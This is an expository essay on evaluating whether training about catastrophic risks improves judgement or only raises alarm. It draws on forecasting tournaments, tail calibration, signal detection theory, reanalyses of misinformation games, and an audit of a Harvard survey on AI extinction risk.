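The officials' Brier scores improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Friedman attributes 91% of that improvement to their greater caution. The training did not cover defence budgets or ceasefires, and even afterwards the officials did worse than someone who always answers 50%. Each official took only one survey, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

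The same lesson could be harmful if people applied it to catastrophes. The trained officials' answers were about 18% closer to 50% than the other group's. Moving every estimate that far would raise a 30% chance only to about 34%, but it would raise a 0.1% chance of extinction to about 9%, roughly ninety times the original estimate. An evaluator who tested people only on ordinary questions would judge the training a success and miss this error.

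Another experiment in the same surveys tested whether officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman wrote two opposite versions of each of 280 questions and randomly assigned officials to one version. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. They added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

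This is a tilt towards false positives, meaning people tend to judge false statements true. Friedman suggests that it may be easier to imagine why a statement would be true than why it would be false, or that people tend to agree with what they read. If the extra 10 points divide evenly, each answer is about 5 points too high. That matters little for an estimate of 60%, but it would turn 0.1% into 5.1%. The experiment doesn't show whether the tilt is that large for very unlikely events. Evaluators could find out by asking half of their participants for the chance that a catastrophe will happen and the other half for the chance that it won't.

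### Precursors and the tournament's first results

Evaluators can also ask about precursors, events that might come before a catastrophe or make one more likely. A serious false alarm might be a precursor of nuclear war, and a jump in AI capabilities might be a precursor of a catastrophe caused by AI. The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters included many short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

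Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules were hard to beat because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

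Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The forecasters overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general.

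These errors are relevant to the disagreement about AI risk, but they can't settle it. The chance that advanced AI causes extinction is the chance that someone builds it, multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction. The benchmark questions mostly provide evidence about the first factor. Suppose a superforecaster gave the group's median estimate of 0.38% because they thought such AI was only 50% likely by 2100. If they became certain it would arrive, their estimate would double to 0.76%, still far below the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap would come from the second factor, which a mathematics competition hardly tests.

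The institute also compared each person's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore don't support the claim that either the most worried or the least worried people are better forecasters.

It would be a mistake to conclude that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term risk. Errors in measuring skill make a real relationship look weaker:

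Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of risk estimates)

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same people. In the surveys by Zhu and colleagues, the accuracy of probability forecasts had a reliability of only 0.26. If accuracy was equally reliable in the tournament, and the risk estimates had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 between the two would appear as about 0.14. With 169 participants, the margin of error is about ±0.15, so the analysis could easily have missed it. The 38 questions may also provide less information than 38 independent questions would, because several AI questions depended on the same unexpected progress.

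The correlation between accuracy and concern can also be zero when accuracy is strongly related to the estimates people give. Suppose the true risk is 1%, the best forecasters all say about 1%, and the worst are equally likely to say 0.01% or 30%. The worst forecasters would then be equally likely to be more or less worried than the best, but they would disagree with each other much more. Evaluators should therefore compare both the typical estimate and the spread of estimates in the more and less accurate groups.

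The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. It includes questions about deadly public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons, which are closer to the catastrophes than scores on a mathematics benchmark are.

### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, the designer chooses the true probability, so the evaluator can compare a person's estimate with it instead of waiting for a rare event. Suppose an imaginary power plant has an accident only if both of its cooling pumps fail on the same day. Each pump fails on 1% of days, independently of the other, so the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 a day. Participants estimate this risk from a record of 1,000 days, which has about a 90% chance of containing no accident. Someone who looks only at past accidents will probably say the risk is zero, while someone who multiplies the pumps' failure rates will get close to the right answer.

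A second version has the same number of failures for each pump, but participants also learn that a power cut stops both pumps about once in 2,000 days. The true chance of an accident is about 6 in 10,000, so a good judge's estimate should be about six times as high as in the first version. A third version leaves out the power cuts and adds a photograph of a burning plant, which should not affect estimates. If training raises estimates equally in all three versions, it has not made people better at using evidence.

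This test is limited because its designer has already decided how the world works. It can measure whether participants notice that two safeguards share a weakness, but not whether they know which safeguards share one in a real nuclear command system. Someone could also do well by treating the exercise as a probability puzzle, yet never think that way about the news.

### Calibration in the tails

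Ordinary calibration can hide mistakes about extremes because it pools them with many more common outcomes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* proposes testing the extremes separately, with one check on how often they occur and another on how large they are. The first compares the number of outcomes above a high threshold with the number the forecasts implied:

Occurrence ratio = actual number above the threshold ÷ expected number above the threshold

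Suppose a forecaster gives each of 400 disease outbreaks a 1% chance of killing more than 100,000 people. They expect four outbreaks that large. If there are 12, their estimates were on average three times too low.

The second check uses only those 12 outbreaks. Each forecast also implies a median death toll for outbreaks that pass 100,000 deaths. If the forecasts are right, about half of the 12 should exceed the implied median. If 11 do, the forecaster has underestimated how bad the worst outbreaks can get.

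Both checks are necessary. Someone who rates every extreme outcome as five times more likely than it is can still be right about how large the extremes are when they occur, and so pass the second check. The first check would catch the error because it compares the forecasts with actual events. It is one of the few tests that can detect a uniform exaggeration of risk, but it requires a hazard that produces enough extremes to count. The researchers applied their method to rainfall in Europe.

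### When accuracy carries over

Three conditions make it more credible that accuracy on test questions extends to forecasts about a catastrophe. The first is that the test questions and the forecasts depend on the same causal knowledge. Questions about small asteroid impacts meet this condition well because much of the same physics applies to large ones. Questions about AI benchmarks meet it only in part, because knowing how fast AI is improving is different from knowing whether people can control it.

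The second condition is that the test covers similar probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecaster who never goes below 1% would look perfect on questions with true chances between 10% and 90%, yet would overestimate a 0.01% risk a hundredfold. Testing such small probabilities takes an enormous number of events. Adding participants doesn't solve this, because if 500 people forecast the same 20 outbreaks, their 10,000 forecasts can be checked against only 20 outcomes.

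The third condition is feedback, because people can correct their habits in a field by learning from many results. Weather forecasters can compare their predictions with the next day's weather, whereas most of Friedman's officials had never received a systematic score. Nobody has had feedback from many results on human extinction, so it has to come from related questions.

| Test | Same causal knowledge | Very small probabilities | Feedback |
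|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of death | Rarely | Yes (botulism killed about 1 American in 100 million a year) | Immediate |
| Seed questions | Yes, if well chosen | Not in the usual format | Immediate, or once the data appear |
| Precursors | In part | Sometimes | After months or years |
| Simulated worlds | Only if the simulation resembles reality | Yes | Immediate |

No single test meets all three conditions, but an evaluator can measure how accuracy changes as events become rarer. In a session on pandemics, participants could estimate the chances that various outbreaks will kill more than 100, 1,000 or 10,000 people. If the occurrence ratio stays close to 1 at each step, the evaluator has some reason to trust their estimates one step beyond the data. If they overestimate the chance of passing the first threshold by a factor of two, the second by five and the third by twenty, the evaluator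 should expect their estimates for a global catastrophe to be even further off.

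## Telling better judgement from a general rise in alarm

An evaluator can check whether training makes people more worried about the dangers that deserve it or about everything, even for catastrophes that have never happened and so have no past cases to count. The test has to include some dangers that don't deserve much worry, because anyone who always answers "serious" would get a perfect score on a list made up entirely of real dangers.

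### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Signal detection theory is the usual method for telling better judgement from a general rise in alarm. It grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or static. Operators could catch more aircraft by raising the alarm at fainter blips, but they would then raise it more often for static too. They could also get better at telling aircraft from static. The theory distinguishes these two changes using the hit rate, H, which is the share of real signals that a person reports, and the false alarm rate, F, which is the share of non-signals that the person reports as signals.

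Suppose a participant in the training session reads about ten real dangers and ten false ones, and marks each as "serious" or "not serious". Every description gives them some impression of danger. Real dangers give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The participant marks a danger as serious if the impression is above some threshold. If the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, then:

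d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The first formula, "d-prime", measures discrimination as the distance between the centres of the two curves, so someone who is guessing scores 0. The second measures response bias, which is 0 for someone who leans neither way, negative for someone who tends to say "serious" and positive for someone who tends to say "not serious".

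*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives hypothetical hit and false alarm rates for superforecasters and ordinary forecasters, loosely based on results from forecasting tournaments. The table adds d′, which measures how well each group tells true signals from false ones, and c, which measures its threshold for raising an alarm.

| Forecaster and threshold | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
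|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster, strict | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Superforecaster, middle | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Superforecaster, lenient | 99% | 90% | 1.04 | −1.80 |
| Ordinary forecaster, strict | 50% | 31% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary forecaster, middle | 84% | 67% | 0.55 | −0.72 |
| Ordinary forecaster, lenient | 99% | 96% | 0.58 | −2.04 |

Someone who moves from the first row to the second has become readier to raise the alarm, but no better at telling real dangers from false ones. They recognise 84% of real dangers instead of 50%, but their false alarms also rise from 16% to 50%, and d′ stays at 0.99. Someone whose hit rate stays at 50% while their false alarm rate falls from 31% to 16% has improved their judgement, because they recognise as many real dangers as before and now dismiss about half of the false ones that used to worry them. An evaluator who counted only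 hits would wrongly conclude that only the first person had improved.

Rates of 0% and 100% need a correction because z is infinite for both. Such rates are common when each person judges only ten dangers of each kind. A standard fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of dangers, so that ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The evaluator does the same for false alarms.

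### Tetlock, Taleb and the cost of a false alarm

Tetlock and his colleagues produced these figures during an argument with Nassim Taleb, the former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, about rare events with enormous effects. In 2022 Taleb and several co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" and objected that tournaments modelled on sport cannot estimate the chances of extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the programme never tried to. US intelligence agencies paid for it because they wanted better answers to questions that would soon be settled, and the organisers chose questions that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes answer.

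In signal detection terms, the superforecasting programme aims to increase d′, the ability to tell real dangers from false ones. Taleb's side wants a lower threshold for sounding the alarm about dangers that could ruin a whole system, even if that means many false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues therefore consider the two programmes complementary.

Taleb's side has good reason to doubt that skill in forecasting tournaments protects much against rare catastrophes. A forecaster who is 10% more accurate about next year's average temperature is of little use if they miss a 1-in-10,000 chance of a sudden 3°C jump. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the benefit of their methods may shrink towards zero as events become rarer. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether choosing and training superforecasters produces teams that can handle such risks.

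Taleb and his co-authors agree that some warnings are frivolous, and they want special precautions only for risks that can multiply through a system. Their position also has a gap, because someone still has to decide which warnings are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues argue that this requires a judgement of probability, even if nobody states it as a number. Without that judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

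Suppose people warn of 100 dangers, of which 10 are real. Each false alarm leads to a needless precaution, counted as a loss of 1 unit. The table shows the total loss from misses and false alarms at each of the superforecasters' three thresholds, for three views of how bad it is to miss a real danger.

| Threshold | Real dangers missed | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 5 | Total if a miss costs 15 | Total if a miss costs 50 |
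|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 14.4 | 39.4 | 89.4 | 264.4 |
| Middle | 1.6 | 45 | 53 | 69 | 125 |
| Lenient | 0.1 | 81 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 86 |

The strict threshold does the least total harm if a miss is given a weight of 5, the middle one if the weight is 15 and the lenient one if it is 50. The forecaster's ability is the same in all three cases. Facts about the hazards can help people estimate how many would die in a catastrophe, but they can't settle how many needless precautions are worth accepting to avoid one. That is a value judgement, so Tetlock and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers.

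Better discrimination also matters less as a miss becomes more costly. If a miss costs 5, an ordinary forecaster with a strict threshold has a total cost of 52.9, so the superforecaster saves about a quarter. If a miss costs 50 and both use the lenient threshold, the totals are 91.4 and 86, a saving of only 6%. If a miss costs 500, acting on all 100 warnings costs less (90) than using any of the superforecaster's three thresholds, which is close to what Taleb's side recommends for ruinous risks. But the cost of acting on every warning rises with the number of frivolous ones. With 990 false dangers and the same 10 real ones, acting on everything costs 990 and the lenient threshold costs 941, so some sorting is worthwhile again.

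An evaluator should therefore report the two measures separately. A training session that only lowers people's threshold doesn't make them better at telling which risks are ruinous, though it may still be useful to a society that has been ignoring such risks.

### When training against fake news only made people distrustful

Researchers have had this argument most thoroughly about misinformation. In *Bad News*, a free online game that takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news site and learns six manipulation techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. The designers hoped it would work like a vaccine. In most experiments, people rated the reliability of true and fake stories from 1 to 7, played the game and rated stories again. They trusted fake stories less afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the players had become better at spotting misinformation.

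That conclusion requires a check on the ratings of true stories, which one of the original studies didn't report and another left out of its main analysis. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19. Here the "signal" is truth, so believing a true story is a hit and believing a fake one is a false alarm.

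They measured discrimination by the area under a curve rather than by d′. To draw the curve, the analyst treats each point on the rating scale as a possible threshold and plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each one. The area under it is approximately the chance that a randomly chosen true story gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always rates true stories higher, and it doesn't require the bell curves to have equal widths. The table shows the average change, in standard deviations, across eight sets of results from people who played one of the games and five from people who played *Tetris* or nothing.

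| Change after the game | Players | Comparison groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Tendency to distrust all stories | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

The players' gain in discrimination was statistically significant, but the comparison groups improved by about half as much with no training. Without those groups, the games would have looked mildly successful.

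The superforecaster figures help to explain how researchers could miss this. Suppose people go from believing 99% of true stories and 90% of fake ones to believing 84% and 50%. Their d′ is about 1 both times, so they have become more distrustful but no better at spotting fakes. Belief in fake stories still falls by 40 points and belief in true ones by only 15, because a shift in threshold has a larger effect on whichever rate is further from 0% or 100%. Higham warns in a later paper that comparing average ratings of true and false content can make researchers think an intervention has improved discernment when it hasn't, and recommends the area under the curve instead.

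*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications of one of the original studies. Teams of psychology students in Canada tested 353 people in total, using eight true tweets instead of the original three. Playing *Bad News* lowered ratings of false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and ratings of true ones by 0.51, and players showed no improvement in telling the two apart. But the replications could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even if the game had lowered ratings of false tweets by the same amount and left ratings of true ones unchanged, the combined sample would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

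The choice of stories can also create an apparent benefit. In the largest of the five studies, with 13,564 players in the reanalysis, discrimination between true and fake stories rose slightly. But the true stories were famous news events that nearly everyone already trusted, while the fake ones were invented by the researchers and people were less sure about them. General distrust could therefore lower the ratings of the fake stories much more easily. A test of concern about catastrophes would have the same flaw if its false dangers were absurd, such as an invasion from Mars. Participants would dismiss these however alarmed they became, so a general rise in alarm would raise only their ratings of the real dangers, which would look like better discrimination.

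A study in India seemed to show a much larger gain, of 0.45 standard deviations. It used different headlines before and after the game and gave everyone the two sets in the same order, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality but reversed the order of the sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination.

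Even a clear increase in distrust can have two explanations. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that players may demand more evidence before they call a story reliable, or may see less evidence of truth in every story. Both produce the same hit and false alarm rates. After training about catastrophes, people might likewise recommend action on weaker evidence, or think every catastrophe more likely. An evaluator can partly separate these explanations by asking people how likely a catastrophe is and, separately, whether the danger deserves action. If only the second answer changes, the threshold for action has probably moved.

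The mix of items can also move the threshold. Most of these studies showed people far more fake stories than true ones, and people who notice this may start to assume that the next story is fake. In the Canadian replications, even the *Tetris* players became slightly more distrustful the second time. Similarly, participants who judge a long list of real catastrophes could learn that "serious" is usually the right answer, so the list should contain about as many false dangers as real ones.

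### Why later results differ, and what feedback adds

The developers of this kind of training later reached a different conclusion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable information from misinformation, without making them more distrustful or more trusting overall.

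Unlike the 2023 reanalysis, the new analysis included videos, and its larger sample could detect smaller benefits. But sample size alone can't explain the disagreement. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pools 30 experiments with 30,530 people, reports that this kind of training made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true from false. That paper and the new analysis must differ in the studies they chose, how they analysed them, or both.

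The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments in the favourable analysis came from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, combining them won't remove it. For instance, the fake stories might contain obvious warning signs that real misinformation usually lacks, so people could learn to recognise the researchers' fakes without getting better at judging the news. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, and the new analysis moved him towards thinking that the training works. Until independent groups find the same benefit with their own stories, it is reasonable to think that some versions of the training help people tell true stories from false ones, but to doubt that most do.

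Feedback might help these games improve players' judgement rather than just make them more suspicious. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added a short exercise to the end of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*. In *Harmony Square*, players judged five headlines, three misleading and two not, and learned whether each answer was right and why. If they called a real headline misleading, they saw a warning against being too sceptical. The table shows how average ratings changed on the scale from 1 to 7.

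| Version of the game | Fake stories | True stories | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* without feedback | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| *Harmony Square* with feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| *Bad News* without feedback | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| *Bad News* with feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

Without feedback, players trusted both fake and true stories less. With feedback, they trusted fake stories less and true stories more, which a general rise or fall in trust can't produce. Most of the benefit came from the increased trust in true stories. The area under the curve, which measures how well ratings separate true stories from fake ones, rose by 0.39 standard deviations among *Harmony Square* players who had feedback, but by only 0.06 among *Bad News* players, so the average ratings make the *Bad News* result look better than it is.

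These players were not randomly assigned, because the researchers ran the versions with and without feedback at different times. In two laboratory experiments with 191 and 321 people, though, those who had feedback were also more accurate a week later. But the meta-analysis of 30 experiments found no significant effect of feedback on discrimination or bias. It did find better discrimination when people were paid for correct answers, which suggests that some could already tell the difference and hadn't been trying.

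Leder and colleagues also think the critics exaggerate the harm. Someone whose rating of a true story falls from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still considers it reliable. Similarly, someone whose estimate for a harmless hazard rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5 million still considers it very unlikely. An evaluator should report how many people's answers cross a level that would change a decision, as well as whether the average moved.

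For catastrophes, feedback has to come from past cases whose outcomes are known. A trainer could mix warnings that proved right with scares that came to nothing, show participants the evidence available at the time, and ask them to judge each case before revealing the outcome. A course that covers only wrongly ignored warnings teaches people that staying calm is always a mistake.

### Hazards that should move in different directions

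The same approach can work for training about catastrophes if the evaluator includes both hazards that people overrate and hazards they underrate. People can meet Weinstein and Sandman's hazard-response criterion even if all their responses rise, but this test requires some to fall. A session that covers both nuclear false alarms and an asteroid whose impact has been ruled out would suit this test.

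The evaluator needs good outside evidence to decide which hazards people overrate, so this part of the test should use hazards with physical data or past scares that have since been settled. The evaluator should also use a separate group of people to identify the hazards that the public overrates. If the evaluator instead picks hazards for which each participant's first answer was unusually high, many of those answers will fall the second time even without training, because some were high by chance.

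Comparison hazards, which the training never mentions, show whether concern has spread to things people learned nothing about. The evaluator can summarise the results with two numbers, using logarithms to base 10 so that tenfold rises and falls count equally:

General shift = average log change for the comparison hazards

Selective shift = (average log change for hazards that should rise − average log change for hazards that should fall) ÷ 2

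| Participant | Hazards that should rise | Hazards that should fall | Comparison hazards | General shift | Selective shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges better | 10 times higher | 10 times lower | No change | 0 | 1 |
| More alarmed | 10 times higher | 10 times higher | 10 times higher | 1 | 0 |
| More reassured | 10 times lower | 10 times lower | 10 times lower | −1 | 0 |
| Learned something and more alarmed | 20 times higher | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 1 | 0.30 |

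The last participant is probably a common type. An evaluator who required every estimate to move in the right direction would call the session a failure for this person, because their estimates for the overrated hazards rose. But those estimates rose less than their other estimates, so the person did respond to the evidence.

The evaluator needs to choose comparison hazards carefully because a sound lesson about one hazard can also apply to others. Someone who learns how often nuclear warning systems failed might sensibly worry more about accidents at laboratories, where people also rely on safeguards and routine, but would have no reason to worry more about volcanoes. The evaluator could include both and predict beforehand that the laboratory estimate may rise somewhat and the volcano estimate should not. Training can also reduce concern about comparison hazards by drawing attention away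 from them. This could offset a general rise in alarm, so finding little overall change in concern about these hazards doesn't rule out such a rise.

The wording of the questions should vary as well, to allow for the tilt towards false positives that Friedman found among officials.

### Sound and flawed arguments

People can move in the right direction for a bad reason. A participant might lower their estimate for the asteroid because the astronomer in the video seemed calm. To check for this, the evaluator can show participants arguments of different quality and see which ones change their estimates. Half of the arguments should support a higher estimate and half a lower one, with both sound and seriously flawed arguments in each half. All should be about equally long, vivid and confident in tone.

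People who disagree greatly about the risk of nuclear war can still agree about which arguments about it are bad. For example, if warning systems had given 20 serious false alarms in 50 years, it would be wrong to conclude that the chance of nuclear war is 40% a year, because that treats every false alarm as a war. It would be sound to conclude that the first safeguard fails often, so the risk is higher than it would be if that safeguard never failed. A flawed argument for a lower estimate is that the risk must be almost zero because there has been no nuclear war since 1945.

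The evaluator records how many people revise their estimates in the direction each argument supports. Such a revision counts as a hit if the argument is sound and a false alarm if it is flawed. The table shows invented results for a group before training and for three groups afterwards.

| Group | Sound, for higher risk | Flawed, for higher risk | Sound, for lower risk | Flawed, for lower risk | d′ in each direction |
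|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |
| More alarmed | 80% | 63% | 37% | 20% | 0.51 |
| More easily persuaded | 80% | 63% | 80% | 63% | 0.51 |
| Better at judging arguments | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 1.35 |

If the evaluator had used only sound arguments for higher risk, all three trained groups would seem to have improved, and the best one would have scored lowest. Adding flawed arguments shows that two of the groups are no better at telling good arguments from bad. The arguments for lower risk then distinguish the alarmed group from the one that now believes whatever it reads.

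The nearest existing example is *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, which used true and false statements, some supporting climate action and some favouring delay. Training that encouraged people to think about accuracy improved their judgement of false statements favouring delay by about 0.11 standard deviations. It did not help with false statements supporting action, or with true statements of either kind. A test containing only false statements favouring delay would have made the benefit look much more general.

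### When nobody agrees which dangers are real

Researchers who study fake news can look up which stories are true, but for the catastrophes that matter most, people disagree about which dangers are real, and an evaluator's view on that can reverse the result. Suppose that both before and after a training session, 84% of participants call pandemics a serious danger and 16% say the same of an asteroid impact that astronomers have ruled out. The share who call AI a serious danger rises from 50% to 84%. An evaluator who thinks the danger from AI is real compares the answers about AI with those about the asteroid and finds that d′, which measures how well participants separate real dangers from false alarms, has risen from about 1 to 2. An evaluator who thinks AI is a false alarm compares them with the answers about pandemics and finds that d′ has fallen from about 1 to 0.

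A partial solution is to rank hazards by how strongly the evidence supports a high probability, without deciding which are real. The area under the curve already works this way, since it depends only on whether a person rates one item above another. With a ranking, the evaluator calculates:

Ordering score = pairs the participant puts in the agreed order ÷ pairs with an agreed order

Six hazards form 15 pairs. Suppose that reviewers with very different views about the overall level of risk agree on which hazard ranks higher in nine of those pairs. A participant who orders five of the nine correctly before training and eight afterwards has improved from 56% to 89%, where guessing would give about 50%. Multiplying all of the participant's estimates by ten would leave the score unchanged.

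Reviewers will find it easier to agree about versions of the same hazard. A laboratory with one working barrier between a virus and the outside world is more dangerous than an otherwise identical laboratory with two. An asteroid that might hit the Earth deserves more concern than one of the same size that will miss. Reviewers can accept these rankings without knowing the probability of a pandemic or an impact. They should rank the hazards independently, before seeing any participant's answers, so that the evaluator can count how often they agree.

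Ranking hazards by the amount of evidence about them is a mistake, because strong evidence can show that a hazard deserves almost no concern. Astronomers, for example, have excellent evidence that some asteroids will miss Earth. A hazard with little evidence either way may deserve more concern than those asteroids do.

The ranking still leaves out pairs on which informed people disagree. Superforecasters and Ord, for example, rank nuclear war and engineered pandemics in opposite orders, so an evaluator would have to drop that pair. Most pairs that include AI may be disputed too. In that case, an evaluator of a session mainly about AI could test whether participants rank other hazards sensibly and can spot flawed arguments about AI, but not whether they now rank AI correctly.

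### When a uniform rise is right

A general rise in concern can be the right correction. If someone's estimate for every catastrophe is a tenth of what the evidence supports, multiplying them all by ten corrects every one, although the person's ordering score and selective shift stay the same. A lower threshold for action can also be an improvement. In the example with 100 warnings, suppose a society considers a missed danger 50 times as bad as a needless precaution. Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one reduces the weighted total of its errors from 264.4 to 86, even though it gets no better at telling real dangers from false ones.

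Whether a general shift helps depends on where people start. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) summarises 303 results from 67 papers on how people judge news. In 203 of those results, people made more errors by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Training that makes such people more distrustful is likely to increase their more common error. An evaluator of training about catastrophic risks likewise needs to measure which way people err at the start before deciding whether greater alarm is good or bad.

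For hazards with known frequencies, the occurrence ratio (actual events divided by the number people expected) can help distinguish better judgement from a general rise in alarm. If the ratio falls from 10 before training to about 1 afterwards, the tenfold rise in people's estimates was a correction. A similar rise in their estimates for catastrophes is then more plausibly a correction too, provided they were making the same mistake about both. If the ratio was already 1 before training, a tenfold rise has made their estimates worse.

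The training should also give participants a reason to raise their estimates for every hazard. A lesson might show them that they treat anything without precedent as impossible, a mistake that applies to volcanoes as much as to AI. Before the training, the evaluator should predict that estimates for the comparison hazards will rise too, at least among people who made that mistake. To check whether this reason caused the rise, the evaluator can give another group an equally polished lesson that reaches the same conclusion through flawed arguments. If that group's estimates rise just as much, the quality of the reasoning probably had little to do with the rise in either group.

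## Auditing a published study and designing a better one

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of AI far more capable than people. Many of them answered the same short survey before and after, and on average they left more worried. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Their study is good for practising the tests because they describe it clearly and because a before-and-after survey is probably the first design an organiser would think of.

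### The Harvard survey

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. One author of the study was therefore measuring the effect of his own talk.

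The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5. They also said how much they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people and had no control group.

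The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median from 50% to 70%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. Mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The table shows how estimates changed by level of previous knowledge, leaving out the one person who had heard nothing about the topic.

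| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

### Going through the tests

Kestin and Soares set out to learn how audiences respond to arguments about AI risk, not to test whether the event corrected an error in judgement. Their results don't show that the rise was a mistake. They also acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk.

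They calculate that the results are 3,734 times as likely if people who changed their answer tended to raise it to the extent observed than if they were equally likely to raise or lower it. This is strong evidence that estimates rose, but it doesn't show why, because frightened people would raise their estimates too. Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the rise came from the event's content and how much from social pressure or answering the same question twice.

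The seven ranges hid some changes and exaggerated others. Someone whose estimate rose fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%, would have chosen "under 5%" both times, while a rise from 39% to 41% would have counted as 20 points. The Harvard survey would have recorded the tournament medians for extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%, as the same answer. The middle range, which contained the median answer before the event, was also labelled "roughly a coin flip", an easy choice for someone with no idea. Asking the question in a second format would have helped to show how many people chose that range because they thought the probability was near 50%.

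The survey had no questions whose answers could contradict each other, so it could not test coherence. The condition that companies proceed unimpeded would have made a good test. Suppose an attendee gives the catastrophe a 70% chance if companies proceed unimpeded and 10% otherwise, and thinks there is a 40% chance that they will. Their overall estimate should be 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 34%. If they also answer 70% when asked for the overall chance, they have probably ignored the condition. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had no such condition and produced a median of 5%, so part of the gap between the researchers and the Harvard audience may come from the wording, as Kestin and Soares accept.

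The survey asked about one hazard at one size, so it had no scope test and no comparison hazard. It could not show whether attendees also left with higher estimates for nuclear war and volcanic eruptions.

It also didn't test what people thought the evidence supported. The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes Soares comparing AI to crabs that start to show signs of progress. He argued that people should become concerned before the crabs win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he pointed to news stories about language models that had won them. Those wins are a good reason to expect more capable AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could control it. Asking about those two points separately could show whether an audience had noticed the difference.

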